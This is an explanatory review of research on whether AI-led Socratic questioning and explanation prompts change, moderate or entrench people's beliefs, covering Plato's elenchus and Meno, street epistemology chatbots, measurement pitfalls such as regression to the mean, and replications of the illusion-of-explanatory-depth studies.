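# Does AI-led Socratic dialogue change beliefs or entrench them?

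## What would count as changing or entrenching a belief?

Socratic questioning means asking someone to state, justify and test a belief without telling them the answer. For most of its history it needed a patient human questioner, but a chatbot can now question thousands of people at once, and researchers have begun to measure how this affects their beliefs. People who favour the method expect it to weaken false beliefs, since anyone who examines a weak reason closely should notice that it is weak. Sceptics suspect that it weakens true beliefs just as much, or that having to spell out the case for a belief makes a person more attached to it.

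To distinguish these possibilities, suppose Anna believes that an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. She rates the claim at 80 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A chatbot asks where she learned this, and she says from a teacher. It asks how the teacher might have known, and she says probably from a book. It asks how wide she thinks the wall is, and she guesses about as wide as a road. When it asks whether she would expect to make out a road from the Moon, Anna admits she had never thought about it like that. Then she rates the claim again.

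Suppose she now says 25. The claim is false, so her belief has moved closer to the truth, which is a correction. But suppose the chatbot also questioned her belief that the Moon causes the tides, which is true and which she also learned from a teacher, and her confidence in it fell from 90 to 60. Then the questioning has produced general doubt, which lowers confidence in true and false beliefs alike. An experimenter who measured only the claim about the wall could not tell correction from general doubt, so the experiment must also question at least one true belief in the same way.

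Moderation is a move from an extreme position towards the middle of the scale, whether or not the middle is correct. The word fits political opinions best. Someone who wanted to ban cars from a whole city and would now settle for closing a few streets has moderated, but may be completely certain about the new position. Studies therefore need to ask about position and certainty separately. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with an AI, measured both. Participants placed themselves on a scale from "not far enough" (0) to "too far" (10) on feminism, then said how certain they were of that belief.

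Anna might also stay at 80, which is no change, or go up to 92, which is entrenchment. A belief can also become entrenched by getting harder to change without getting stronger. Anna might say 80 again but have a new defence (the wall is thousands of kilometres long, so surely it can be seen), and the next week dismiss a friend's photograph. Two ratings on the same afternoon would miss this. The backfire effect, which has its own section below, is narrower. It occurs when a correction leaves someone believing a falsehood more strongly than they would have without it.

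One explanation for entrenchment is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning shaped by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Someone reasoning this way readily accepts evidence that supports that conclusion and looks for faults in the rest.

### The elenchus, and the slave in the *Meno*

In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates cross-examines people who claim to know something about virtue, a method scholars call the elenchus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, the partner must answer every question according to his own beliefs, and he, not the audience, judges the outcome. Gregory Vlastos, a scholar of ancient philosophy, described the usual course in 1983, and Citizendium's *Elenchus* illustrates it with a claim about courage. The partner asserts that courage is endurance of the soul. Socrates gets him to agree that courage is always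 a fine thing and that ignorant endurance is not, so courage cannot simply be endurance. The partner, who started out confident, can no longer support his claim, and the conversation often reaches an impasse, called *aporia* in Greek.

In a Socratic refutation, someone claims P and then admits Q and R, which together imply that P is false. The three cannot all be true, but as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socratic elenchus or refutation* points out, this doesn't show which of them is false. Anna has admitted that the wall is about as wide as a road and that nobody could see a road from the Moon, so she can resolve the contradiction by giving up her original claim about the wall. But she can also keep that false claim by rejecting a true one and deciding that the wall must be far wider than she thought. Or she can hold all three beliefs a little less firmly.

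Scholars have argued for decades over whether the elenchus can establish anything. Hugh Benson, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks it may show only that the partner is confused, whereas Vlastos held that Socrates has grounds for trusting beliefs that have survived many such tests. *Socratic philosophizing* (2020) reports that Vlastos, under criticism, conceded that his description of the method fits only one dialogue, the *Gorgias*.

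In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates makes his boldest claim about what questions can do, using a geometry problem. He draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet for one of Meno's slaves, who has never studied geometry. He asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The slave says they would be twice as long, or four feet. Under questioning, he sees that four-foot sides give an area of sixteen square feet. He then tries three feet, which gives nine. When Socrates asks again, the slave says he does not know. Socrates counts this as progress because the slave no longer thinks he knows the answer and will now want to find it.

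So far, Socrates has used questions to show the slave that two of his answers are wrong, but has not led him to the right one. He then draws three more squares beside the first, making one large square of sixteen square feet, and asks whether a line "reaching from corner to corner" cuts each small square in half. Four such lines enclose four halves of two square feet each, or eight square feet in total. The side the slave was looking for is therefore the diagonal of the original square. Its length is the square root of eight, about 2.83 feet, which he would hardly have found by trying whole numbers.

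Socrates insists that he has only asked questions and taught nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno* calls these "leading questions" and says that Socrates eventually shows the slave the answer in the form of a question, but it puts more weight on the slave working through the reasoning for himself. Both observations are fair, but Socrates drew the diagonal, and the slave got from doubt to the truth only after he had seen it. Geometry also suits this method, because once the line is there anyone can check the rest by counting. Anna cannot work out by reasoning alone how small an object the human eye can pick out at the distance of the Moon, so at some point she needs a fact.

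Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates questions Meno about virtue, a subject on which Meno has given many speeches. Meno complains that Socrates has numbed him like a torpedo fish: "now I cannot say one word as to what it is" (Perseus Digital Library translation). The slave continues the inquiry after being numbed, but Meno, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, goes back to asking Socrates to tell him the answer.

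### Street epistemology, and how to make a chatbot do it

Street epistemology is the modern practice closest to what the chatbot experiments test. The philosopher Peter Boghossian introduced it in 2013 in *A Manual for Creating Atheists*, as a way for atheists to talk with religious believers. Practitioners have since used it to discuss ghosts, gun control and immigration. The questioner is supposed to examine how a person came to a belief and how reliable that way of forming beliefs is, and to let the person draw the conclusion. Street Epistemology's *A method and a movement* lists the steps: build rapport, settle on one specific claim, ask the person to rate their confidence in it on a scale, ask for their reasons, and then ask how they judge whether those reasons are good.

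The Alignment Forum's *Street Epistemology* gives a typical pair of questions. The questioner asks for the main reason for a belief, then asks what would happen to the belief if that reason turned out to be wrong. If Anna cites her teacher as her main reason but says she would be just as confident even if the teacher had made the whole thing up, then her belief never depended on the teacher, and there is little point in discussing the teacher further.

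Practitioners mostly keep their own facts out of the conversation. The FAQ on the movement's website, Street Epistemology, attributes this partly to an early interest in the backfire effect and partly to the worry that contradicting people turns a joint inquiry into a quarrel. LessWrong's *Street epistemology* gives a related reason, that confrontation encourages motivated reasoning. The FAQ also lists leading questions among the manipulative behaviours to avoid, a rule Socrates breaks when he draws the diagonal. It acknowledges that around 2015 and 2016 the emphasis was on "adjusting confidence downwards". That emphasis fits poorly with the movement's principle that confidence should match the quality of the reasons, since a person with good reasons for a true belief should end the conversation at least as confident as before. According to the FAQ, whether the practice works remains to be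 determined.

Turning a chatbot into this kind of questioner takes very little engineering. Developers usually do it with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on example conversations. *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (2026) finds that existing Socratic chatbots rely on one method or the other. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) used a prompt to turn OpenAI's GPT-4 into "Chip" for an experiment described in a later section. They instructed Chip to be friendly, curious and humble, to ask one question at a time, and never to evaluate or praise an answer. They also told it to ask how the person came to the belief, what reservations they had, and how they would view evidence against it.

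These instructions are less neutral than they sound. Chip was to guide people towards contradictions in their beliefs and close with a summary that highlighted where they had shown willingness to reconsider. The prompt has no instruction to point out where a belief had held up well.

Chip is a question-only AI, meaning a chatbot told to ask about a belief and to supply no facts or counterarguments. An evidence-giving AI is told to answer a person's belief with facts and counterarguments. It may ask questions too, but it also brings in things the person did not know. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used a prompt of this kind for its standard treatment, giving the model the person's conspiracy theory, their rating of it and their reasons, along with the goal of persuading them to stop believing it. The chatbot that questioned Anna falls between the two, because it stated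 no facts but its question about the road introduced something new, much as the diagonal did.

### How experiments measure the change

Most of these experiments use a rating like Anna's. Costello and colleagues had participants describe a conspiracy theory they found credible, used an AI model to restate it in one sentence, and asked participants to rate that sentence from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative AI conversations, also used a 0 to 100 slider, because a scale with only a few options misses small shifts and people who start at the top can't register an increase. Meyer and colleagues used a scale of 0 to 10.

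The rating after the conversation means little without a comparison. In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment or control group, so that the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues had the control group talk with the same AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. Any effect of simply chatting with a machine, or of answering the same question twice, would then appear in both groups. A follow-up weeks or months later tests whether a change lasts or was only a passing concession to the chatbot.

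The control group matters most when researchers select strong believers, as they usually do, because people chosen for extreme ratings tend to give less extreme ones when asked again, even without treatment. This is called regression to the mean. Among the people who say 85 today, some always say about 85, while others usually say 70 but watched a persuasive video last night. People who usually say 85 but woke up doubtful and said 65 are excluded from the study. At the second rating, people tend to return to their usual answers, so the chosen group's average drops.

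To put invented numbers on this, suppose a large population rates the claim about the wall at 50 on average, and the correlation between ratings a week apart is 0.8. Researchers select a group of believers whose first ratings average 85. With no treatment at all, their expected second average is the population mean plus 0.8 times their distance from it:

50 + 0.8 × (85 − 50) = 78

Suppose a group's average score would fall by 7 points without any intervention. If half of the group talks to a chatbot and their average falls from 85 to 73, a study without a control group would report a fall of 12 points, although the chatbot caused only 5 of them.

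The same arithmetic can hide entrenchment. If a different chatbot left its users at 82, their ratings would have dropped by 3 points and the conversation would look mildly helpful. But without the conversation their ratings would have dropped to 78, so the chatbot would have kept their belief 4 points higher.

Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, warn that in uncontrolled studies people are likely to mistake regression to the mean for a real treatment effect. The shift can be large. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* reports on 34 people in the control group of a health-coaching study, selected for low physical-health scores. Their average rose by 8.28 points, one standard deviation of the whole sample, while a standard formula predicted 3.38. With only 34 people the estimate is rough, but it is a good reason to prefer a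 real control group to a calculated correction. A control group also accounts for changes unrelated to regression, such as natural recovery. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* found that waiting-list patients in psychotherapy trials for depression improved by 0.37 standard deviations on average.

The drift in conspiracy beliefs can be small. In the second experiment of Costello and colleagues, belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory with the AI and by 1.4 points in the control group, so the treatment accounts for about 13.2 points of the drop.

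To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert such differences into an effect size, usually Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference in standard deviations. Ratings before treatment in that experiment had a standard deviation of about 15, and 13.2 divided by 15 gives a *d* of 0.88. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The size of *d* depends on which standard deviation is used. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard treatment, and the standard deviation was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. They divided by the average of the two and reported a *d* of 0.54. Dividing by the pre-conversation figure alone would have given 0.70. That figure is low partly because they kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or more, which limited starting ratings to the upper half of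 the scale. When two studies use the same scale, it is safer to compare the differences in points.

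## Does explaining how something works moderate opinions?

A Socratic questioner can use an explanation prompt, which asks someone to explain step by step how a thing works or how a policy would produce its effects. The prompt contains no facts or counterarguments, so any change in the person's view has to come from the attempt to explain. Psychologists began testing such prompts in 2002, and by 2013 they had evidence that the prompts moderated political opinions. Later experiments mostly failed to find the same effect.

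### Zips, capitals and cooking pasta

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil began with everyday objects in 2002. They used examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to teach participants to rate their own understanding on a 7-point scale. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including a can opener and a zip. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They also tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

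People claimed less understanding after writing their explanations than before. Trying to explain exposes what Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do.

Explaining how something works usually lowers people's self-rated understanding of it by a fraction of a point. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people online rate their understanding of six devices and explain one of them. (Ethan Meyers, the lead author, is not the Meyer who built the chatbot Chip.) The average rating for the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60 out of 7, a small effect by the usual rule of thumb (Cohen's *d* = 0.20).

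Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This makes sense, because most people can easily tell whether they have an answer when asked for a capital, and have had plenty of practice, but they rarely have to explain how a zip works. Explanations also have no natural end, as The Decision Lab's *Why do we think we understand the world more than we actually do?* points out, so a person who can begin one may assume they could continue.

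A further reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone struggling to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may ask "How does this work?" but want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves carry the signal. Similarly, people who rate their understanding of a zip may be rating their ability to use one. They realize the researchers meant how the parts work only when asked for an explanation.

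If people had only misunderstood the scale, the fall in their ratings would not show overconfidence. Meyers and colleagues tried to rule this out in two further experiments. Before both ratings, they told people that understanding meant being able to describe every step in order and say how each caused the next. Ratings still fell after people gave an explanation.

### Why does explaining a zip lower people's ratings for snow?

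On the usual account, trying to explain something exposes a gap in a person's understanding of that particular thing. A man who tries to explain how a zip works finds he can't say what the slider does to the teeth, so he lowers his rating of how well he understands zips. His rating for snow should stay the same, because he has learned nothing about snow.

Most experiments could not test this prediction, because participants rated only the explained item a second time. Meyers and colleagues had their participants rate all six items again. Their second experiment, with 327 people, added a control group who copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The third, with 264 people, kept the control group and used two devices, snow, earthquakes and two economic topics as its items. One of the economic topics was how trade with China affects the average American.

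| Experiment | Item rated | First rating | Second rating | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The one explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | Others, not explained | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | The one explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Others, not explained | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | All six, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | The one explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3 | Others, not explained | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
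| 3 | All six, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Participants' ratings of things they had not been asked to explain fell at least as much as their ratings of things they had explained. Ratings also fell in the control group, who had only copied a paragraph. People in that group may have used the extra time to reconsider, or taken the repeated question as a hint that they had exaggerated the first time. Beyond the control group's fall, ratings of explained items fell by 0.17 points in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third, while ratings of unexplained items fell by 0.25 and 0.27.

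In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers rated their understanding of speedometers higher than before and their understanding of everything else lower. People who explained snow showed the same pattern. They are unlikely to have found a gap in their understanding of what they explained, yet their confidence in other things fell. The pattern also counts against the idea that participants were just giving the answers the experimenters seemed to want, because then all the ratings should have moved in the same direction.

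The groups who had to explain something were smaller than the control groups (156 people against 172, then 119 against 145), which suggests that some people gave up on the task. If the more reflective people stayed, the falls may be larger than they would be among people in general. Meyers and colleagues reply that the imbalance was greater in the third experiment, where the effects were smaller.

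Meyers's (2024) doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, reports six experiments and concludes that failing to explain something has two effects. It shows people the gaps in their knowledge of that thing, as the usual account holds, but it also temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. To test for the first effect, Meyers used ChatGPT to grade the written explanations. The more people had overrated their understanding compared with the quality of their explanation, the more they lowered their rating, but only for the item they had explained.

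Meyers also found that film plots did produce the illusion, contrary to Rozenblit and Keil's finding, while common procedures again did not. When Meyers included common procedures among the items in the earlier design, the illusion disappeared completely. Thinking about something they can do may restore people's confidence, but there could be other explanations.

The general effect is a problem for a Socratic questioner. Suppose a chatbot asks Anna to explain how the eye makes out distant objects, and she can't. She may then lower her rating of how well she understands that, but also of how well she understands the tides, which she may understand perfectly well. The question would have made her doubt her knowledge in general.

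### The 2013 experiments on policy

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, applied the method to politics. They suspected that people hold extreme views on complicated policies partly because they overestimate how well they understand them. If so, asking people to explain a policy should make them less sure that they understand it and move their views towards the middle of the scale.

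For their first experiment they recruited 198 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The six policies included sanctions on Iran, a national flat tax, a single-payer health system and a cap-and-trade scheme for carbon emissions. Participants rated their position from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). To measure extremity, the researchers took the distance from the midpoint:

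extremity = |position − 4|

The scale runs from 0 to 3 and ignores which side a person is on, so someone at 2 and someone at 6 both score 2.

Each participant explained how two policies work. Average self-rated understanding then fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7, much as it falls when people explain how a zip works. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. A drop of about that size would result if one rating in eight moved one point towards the middle and the rest didn't change.

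Fernbach and colleagues worried that someone who had just written a poor explanation might feel obliged to report a milder view, so they had the other 111 participants give their positions only after explaining. This group's average extremity was 1.19, against 1.41 for the first group before explaining. The difference was barely statistically significant (F = 3.97, against a threshold of about 3.89).

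Fernbach and colleagues also asked people how certain they felt after explaining. More uncertain people tended to hold milder positions (a correlation of −0.75 between uncertainty and extremity), and people whose sense of understanding had dropped further tended to feel more uncertain (0.31). The researchers inferred that failing to explain something makes people uncertain, which in turn moderates their positions. But people near the middle of a scale tend to be less certain even when they haven't explained anything, so the first correlation adds little support for this inference.

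The second experiment tested whether any hard thinking about a policy would have the same effect. Some participants again received an explanation prompt, while others received a reasons prompt, which asked them to list their reasons for holding a view. For example, someone who supports a ban on cars in the city centre would have to explain who would enforce it, how deliveries would get through, where the displaced traffic would go and how all this would lead to cleaner air. If asked only for her reasons, she could write that cars are noisy and children deserve safe streets. According to Fernbach and colleagues, reasons can draw on values, hearsay and general principles, none of which takes much knowledge.

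Of the 141 people recruited, 112 passed an attention check and were kept. Of these, 47 were asked to explain how policies work and 65 to give reasons for their views. Two of the six policies were lost to a programming error. As before, people who explained a policy felt they understood it less, and their views became less extreme. Being asked for reasons left average extremity unchanged and lowered felt understanding only slightly, mainly among people who couldn't think of a reason. Participants who gave an evaluation of the policy as their reason did become more extreme.

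The claim that explaining moderates views more than listing reasons does depends on a direct comparison of the two changes. Fernbach and colleagues report the difference as significant at *p* < .05, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than one time in twenty if the prompts had the same effect. But their test statistic, F = 3.90 with 1 and 110 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a *p* of about .051. The difference between .049 and .051 is unimportant, but a result this close to the threshold is weak evidence for the paper's key contrast.

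The third experiment by Fernbach and colleagues offered participants money to donate instead of asking them for a second rating. Of 101 recruits, 92 passed the attention check. They gave their positions on either cap and trade or a flat tax, then either explained how the policy works (45 people) or listed reasons for their position (47). Each then received a 20-cent bonus, a fifth of their pay for taking part, which they could keep, turn down, or donate to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Nobody gave to the side they opposed. Among people who started with the most extreme positions, those who listed reasons were more likely to donate than those who explained the policy. The task made no significant difference among people with the mildest positions.

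Fernbach and colleagues concluded that explaining reduces donations. But everyone in this experiment either explained or listed reasons, and no group did an unrelated task for comparison. The same difference in donations between the two groups would appear if explaining had no effect and listing reasons made committed people more willing to give.

### Larger samples, and no moderation

In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications, meaning they recorded their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data. Two closely followed the experiment that compared explanations with reasons, with 306 and 405 people where the original had 112. The third, with 343 people, was partly a close copy of the donation experiment and partly a new test of the same idea.

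In Crawford and Ruscio's replication, people again felt that they understood a policy less after trying to explain it. Their positions did not become less extreme, nor did their favouritism towards their own political side. None of the key effects was statistically significant. Crawford and Ruscio also ran a "small telescopes" analysis, which checks whether the original, smaller study would have had a fair chance of detecting effects of the size found in the replication. Only one of the effects was large enough.

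In the same experiments, people who justified their existing beliefs held them more strongly afterwards, probably because people who are asked for reasons mostly recall favourable ones. This casts further doubt on the donation result, since the reasons prompt alone could have produced a difference between the two prompts. It doesn't account for the 2013 paper's finding that opinions also became less extreme within the groups that explained, but those groups had only 87 and 47 people. Small studies that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the effect, and a true effect near zero fits the evidence as a whole better than the original figures do.

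In *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) reported three replications and extensions on a much larger scale, with 5,139 Hong Kong citizens in the aftermath of the city's political conflict. People took more extreme positions when they articulated their understanding of a policy. That looks like entrenchment, the opposite of what Fernbach and colleagues had reported. Walker and colleagues changed the place and period and also chose more controversial policies, so it is hard to say which change made the difference. Whatever the cause, a chatbot's designer could not count on an effect that reverses when the setting changes.

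Even if feeling more ignorant doesn't change people's policy positions, it might make them more tolerant of opponents. Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo (2018) tested this in *I know that I know nothing*. People tend to dislike groups whose political and social views differ from their own, and the researchers expected this link to weaken in people who had just discovered how little they understood. In a first experiment, 296 people rated how much the views of 20 social groups differed from their own, then either explained three policies or listed reasons for their positions on them, and then rated their feelings about the groups. Explaining made no difference overall. An exploratory analysis suggested that it had weakened the link among political moderates, so the researchers tested that in a second experiment with 492 people and 30 groups.

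Felt understanding fell by 0.24 points after explaining and did not change significantly after listing reasons, so the prompt worked as intended. But the link between difference and dislike was nearly the same after both tasks. With both measures rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the slope for moderates was 0.26 after listing reasons and 0.23 after explaining. For people with extreme ideologies, it was 0.41 after listing reasons and 0.40 after explaining. The promising result from the first experiment was probably due to chance.

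In the second experiment, 41 per cent of the people assigned to explain policies quit before the end, against 25 per cent of those assigned to list reasons. Anyone who found explaining humiliating or tedious could close the browser tab, and those who did may have been the people whose confidence could have dropped most. A chatbot that asks for explanations would have the same dropout problem outside an experiment, where nobody pays users to stay.

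The Decision Lab, a behavioural-science consultancy, describes a similar result on a less political subject. In a study at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, students explained how ChatGPT works. Afterwards they felt they understood it less, but their moral views about using it for assignments and their intention to use it did not change.

### Are sacred values the exception?

Steven Sloman, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, returned to the problem with Vives in *Is political extremism supported by an illusion of understanding?* (2022). They argue that explaining how something works moderates views based on consequences but not views based on sacred values, which are commitments a person won't trade for any benefit.

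One opponent of the car ban might think it would ruin the shops, while another thinks the state has no right to tell people where they may drive. If both try and fail to explain how the ban would work, the first has a reason to be less sure, because her opposition depended on a prediction. The second can admit he knows nothing about deliveries or displaced traffic and still object on the same grounds. This would explain how people can come to feel they understand a policy less without changing their opinion of it.

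The distinction between matters of consequence and sacred values is sensible, but it doesn't fit the failed replications very well. Crawford and Ruscio stayed close to the original 2013 experiment, which dealt with the retirement age, health care, a flat tax and carbon trading. Explaining these policies should have moderated opinions in both experiments if people saw them as matters of consequence, and in neither if they held them sacred. Americans may have come to see some of them in more moral terms in the years between, which is plausible for health care but harder to believe of the flat tax.

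Fernbach and colleagues' first experiment gives the idea little support. The two policies on which explaining barely changed anyone's position were merit pay for teachers and a higher retirement age. People argue about both mostly in terms of their effects, and neither obviously involves a sacred value.

Voelkel and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They let participants choose the three policies they found most important and asked how closely their feelings about each were connected to their core moral beliefs. Moral conviction is not quite the same as a sacred value, but Sloman and Vives's account suggests that explaining should have more effect on people with low moral conviction. Voelkel and colleagues found no sign of this, but their estimate was imprecise, with a margin of error of about a third of a point in either direction, roughly as large as the entire link between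 difference and dislike. Participants' moral conviction was also high on average (0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1), so there were few people with low conviction to compare, and the study measured dislike of other groups rather than extremity on a policy. The result therefore counts only slightly against Sloman and Vives.

Sacred values could be the reason that explaining a controversial policy has no effect, but they don't account for the Hong Kong result, in which positions were more extreme.

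A decisive test would need to classify participants' views before anyone explained anything. Researchers could ask each participant, much as a street epistemologist would, whether they would still hold the view if its predicted effects turned out not to happen. They would register the prediction that only people who answer no will moderate, and then assign explanation prompts at random. Otherwise, if the prompt failed on a policy, researchers could too easily decide afterwards that the policy must have been sacred.

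### Does failing to explain make people easier to persuade?

Asking people to explain how something works might be useful even if it never changes their opinions by itself, because someone who has just found out how little they know might listen more carefully to a good argument. So a chatbot could ask for an explanation first and then supply facts.

Humiston's 2023 MIT thesis, *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, tested this sequence. David Rand, one of the three researchers behind *Just the Facts*, supervised it. Humiston first confirmed, with a much larger sample than earlier studies used, that explaining a policy makes people feel they understand it less. In the main experiment, some participants tried to explain a policy and others did not, and some people in each group then received a persuasive argument. According to The Decision Lab, the comparison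 group did a neutral task, such as describing their morning routine, and the argument supported the side the participant opposed.

Humiston predicted that the argument would work better on people who had tried to explain the policy, but they changed their positions less than people in the control condition did.

The title attributes this to revealing the illusion, but the experiment can't quite establish that. People who explained the policy also spent several minutes thinking about it, while the control group thought about breakfast. Any sustained thought about the policy might have made the argument less effective, perhaps because people had already considered some of its points or now had an account of their own to defend. A third group that listed reasons would have helped separate the effect of feeling ignorant from the effect of thinking about the policy.

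An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020) told some people what most professional economists thought about an economic question, and told others that members of the public held the same view. After failing to explain the issue, people moved further towards that view if it was attributed to economists than if it was attributed to the public. There was no such difference without an explanation task. Trying to explain something irrelevant, such as how a helicopter takes off, also produced the difference, which fits the finding that one failure lowers confidence in general.

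The two results may be compatible. A person who realises that she doesn't understand trade policy has good reason to defer to people who do. But she has to judge an argument against her position for herself, and she has just learned that she is badly placed to do so. Keeping her old view may then seem safer than following reasoning she can't check. This is a guess, as no experiment has compared an expert consensus with an argument after the same failed explanation. If it is right, a question followed by evidence would work best when people regard the chatbot as an expert, whether or not it is one.

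### Chatbot explanations and felt understanding

People mostly use chatbots to get explanations rather than give them, which could strengthen the illusion that they understand. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may think they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one when it comes from a source they trust.

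Explanations *of* AI systems can have this effect. The Decision Lab reports on two studies from Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, one with 40 participants and one with 107 online workers. The researchers showed people simple explanations of how an AI model had reached individual decisions. When the participants later examined their understanding of the whole model more closely, they realised they knew much less than they had thought.

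Aslanov's study, *Overconfidence without Understanding*, tested explanations from an AI on 102 university students. One group asked a customised version of ChatGPT for explanations and received answers that the researchers had fixed in advance. Another group read the same texts without a chatbot, and a control group read nothing. Each student then predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, wrote the explanations and rated them.

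The gap between students' predictions and their later ratings of their own explanations was widest in the ChatGPT group. These students also wrote less accurate explanations than those who had read the same texts directly, according to human coders' ratings and measures of the writing such as length and similarity in meaning to other text. Both groups had the same information, so poorer answers from the chatbot cannot explain the difference. Something about getting the information in a conversation seems to have made students more confident in their understanding but less accurate in their explanations. They may have read less attentively, or assumed they understood an answer because it was easy to ask for.

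With about 34 students in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, and a wide gap between prediction and later judgement can come from a high prediction or a harsh judgement. Overconfidence is the more likely cause because the explanations were also poorer. In experiments with AIs that give evidence, researchers usually ask people how strongly they now believe a claim. Given the poorer explanations here, they could also ask people to explain the evidence in their own words.

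## Why can thinking about a view strengthen it?

Crawford and Ruscio found that people held their political beliefs more strongly after being asked to justify them, even though nobody had told them anything new. The simplest explanation is that they miscounted their evidence, which people can do without wanting a belief to be true.

### Counting a reason twice

Suppose Ben is 70% sure that closing the city centre to cars would help its shops. A chatbot asks him why, and he recalls three reasons: people on foot stop to look in windows, cafés could put tables in the road, and a nearby town did well after trying it. He had already counted all three when he settled on 70%, but each now feels like new evidence.

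Log-odds give a way to work out how far this would move him. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For Ben:

log-odds = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so each one adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Suppose each of Ben's reasons is worth 0.2. That is weak evidence, about 1.22 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. If he wrongly counts all three as new, his confidence rises to about 81%:

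0.85 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.45

Now suppose the chatbot had used a reservations prompt, which asks someone to list their doubts about a view they hold. Ben recalls that deliveries would be harder and that older customers come by car. If he counts these two doubts as new, and they weigh as much as his reasons did, his confidence falls to about 61%:

0.85 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.45

He has learned nothing in either conversation. Having already counted all five points, he should still be at 70%.

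If people make this mistake, asking for reasons will raise their confidence and asking for reservations will lower it, whether or not the claim is true. A chatbot that asked only for reservations would then make people doubt true claims as well as false ones. Experiments on considering the opposite, covered in a later section, come close to testing this. Ben's error would also be harder to see in a more confident person. The same three reasons would move someone from 95% to just 97%, a change that a study of strong believers using a 0-to-100 scale could easily miss.

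Recalling reasons can justify more confidence. If Ben had forgotten the nearby town when he said 70%, remembering it should make him more confident. But a prompt for reasons on one side brings back only the forgotten points on that side.

Crawford and Ruscio's result fits the prediction for prompts that ask people for reasons, but Fernbach and colleagues found no change in average extremity after using such prompts. Blumenau (2025) points out in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* that, according to some models of how people form attitudes, having to justify political views could instead make them less polarised.

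### Ninety seconds of thought

In the 1970s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues found that people's feelings about something tend to become more extreme when they just think about it for a while. Psychologists call this the mere thought effect. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) tested one explanation, that thinking adds new beliefs that agree with the old feeling.

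In one experiment, 64 psychology students read descriptions of invented people, each made up of either four or eight adjectives, and rated how much they liked each person from −7 to +7. For each student, the researchers picked two people the student fairly liked and two they fairly disliked. The student reread each description, spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or answering general-knowledge questions, and then rated the person again. After thinking, 52% of ratings became more extreme, compared with 39% after the quiz. The difference only just reached statistical significance (F = 4.02, against a threshold of about 4.01).

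The effect came from the shorter descriptions, which had four adjectives. Ratings of these became 0.53 points more extreme after thinking and 0.34 points less extreme after the quiz. Regression to the mean would produce some drift towards the middle, because the researchers had picked fairly strong ratings. With eight adjectives, ratings became about 0.13 points less extreme in both groups.

Tesser and Cowan had expected this, because a short description leaves more to fill in. A student who reads that a man is kind and honest may decide he is probably generous too, and like him more for it. But the student guessed at the generosity from the kindness, so, like Ben's recalled reasons, it isn't new evidence.

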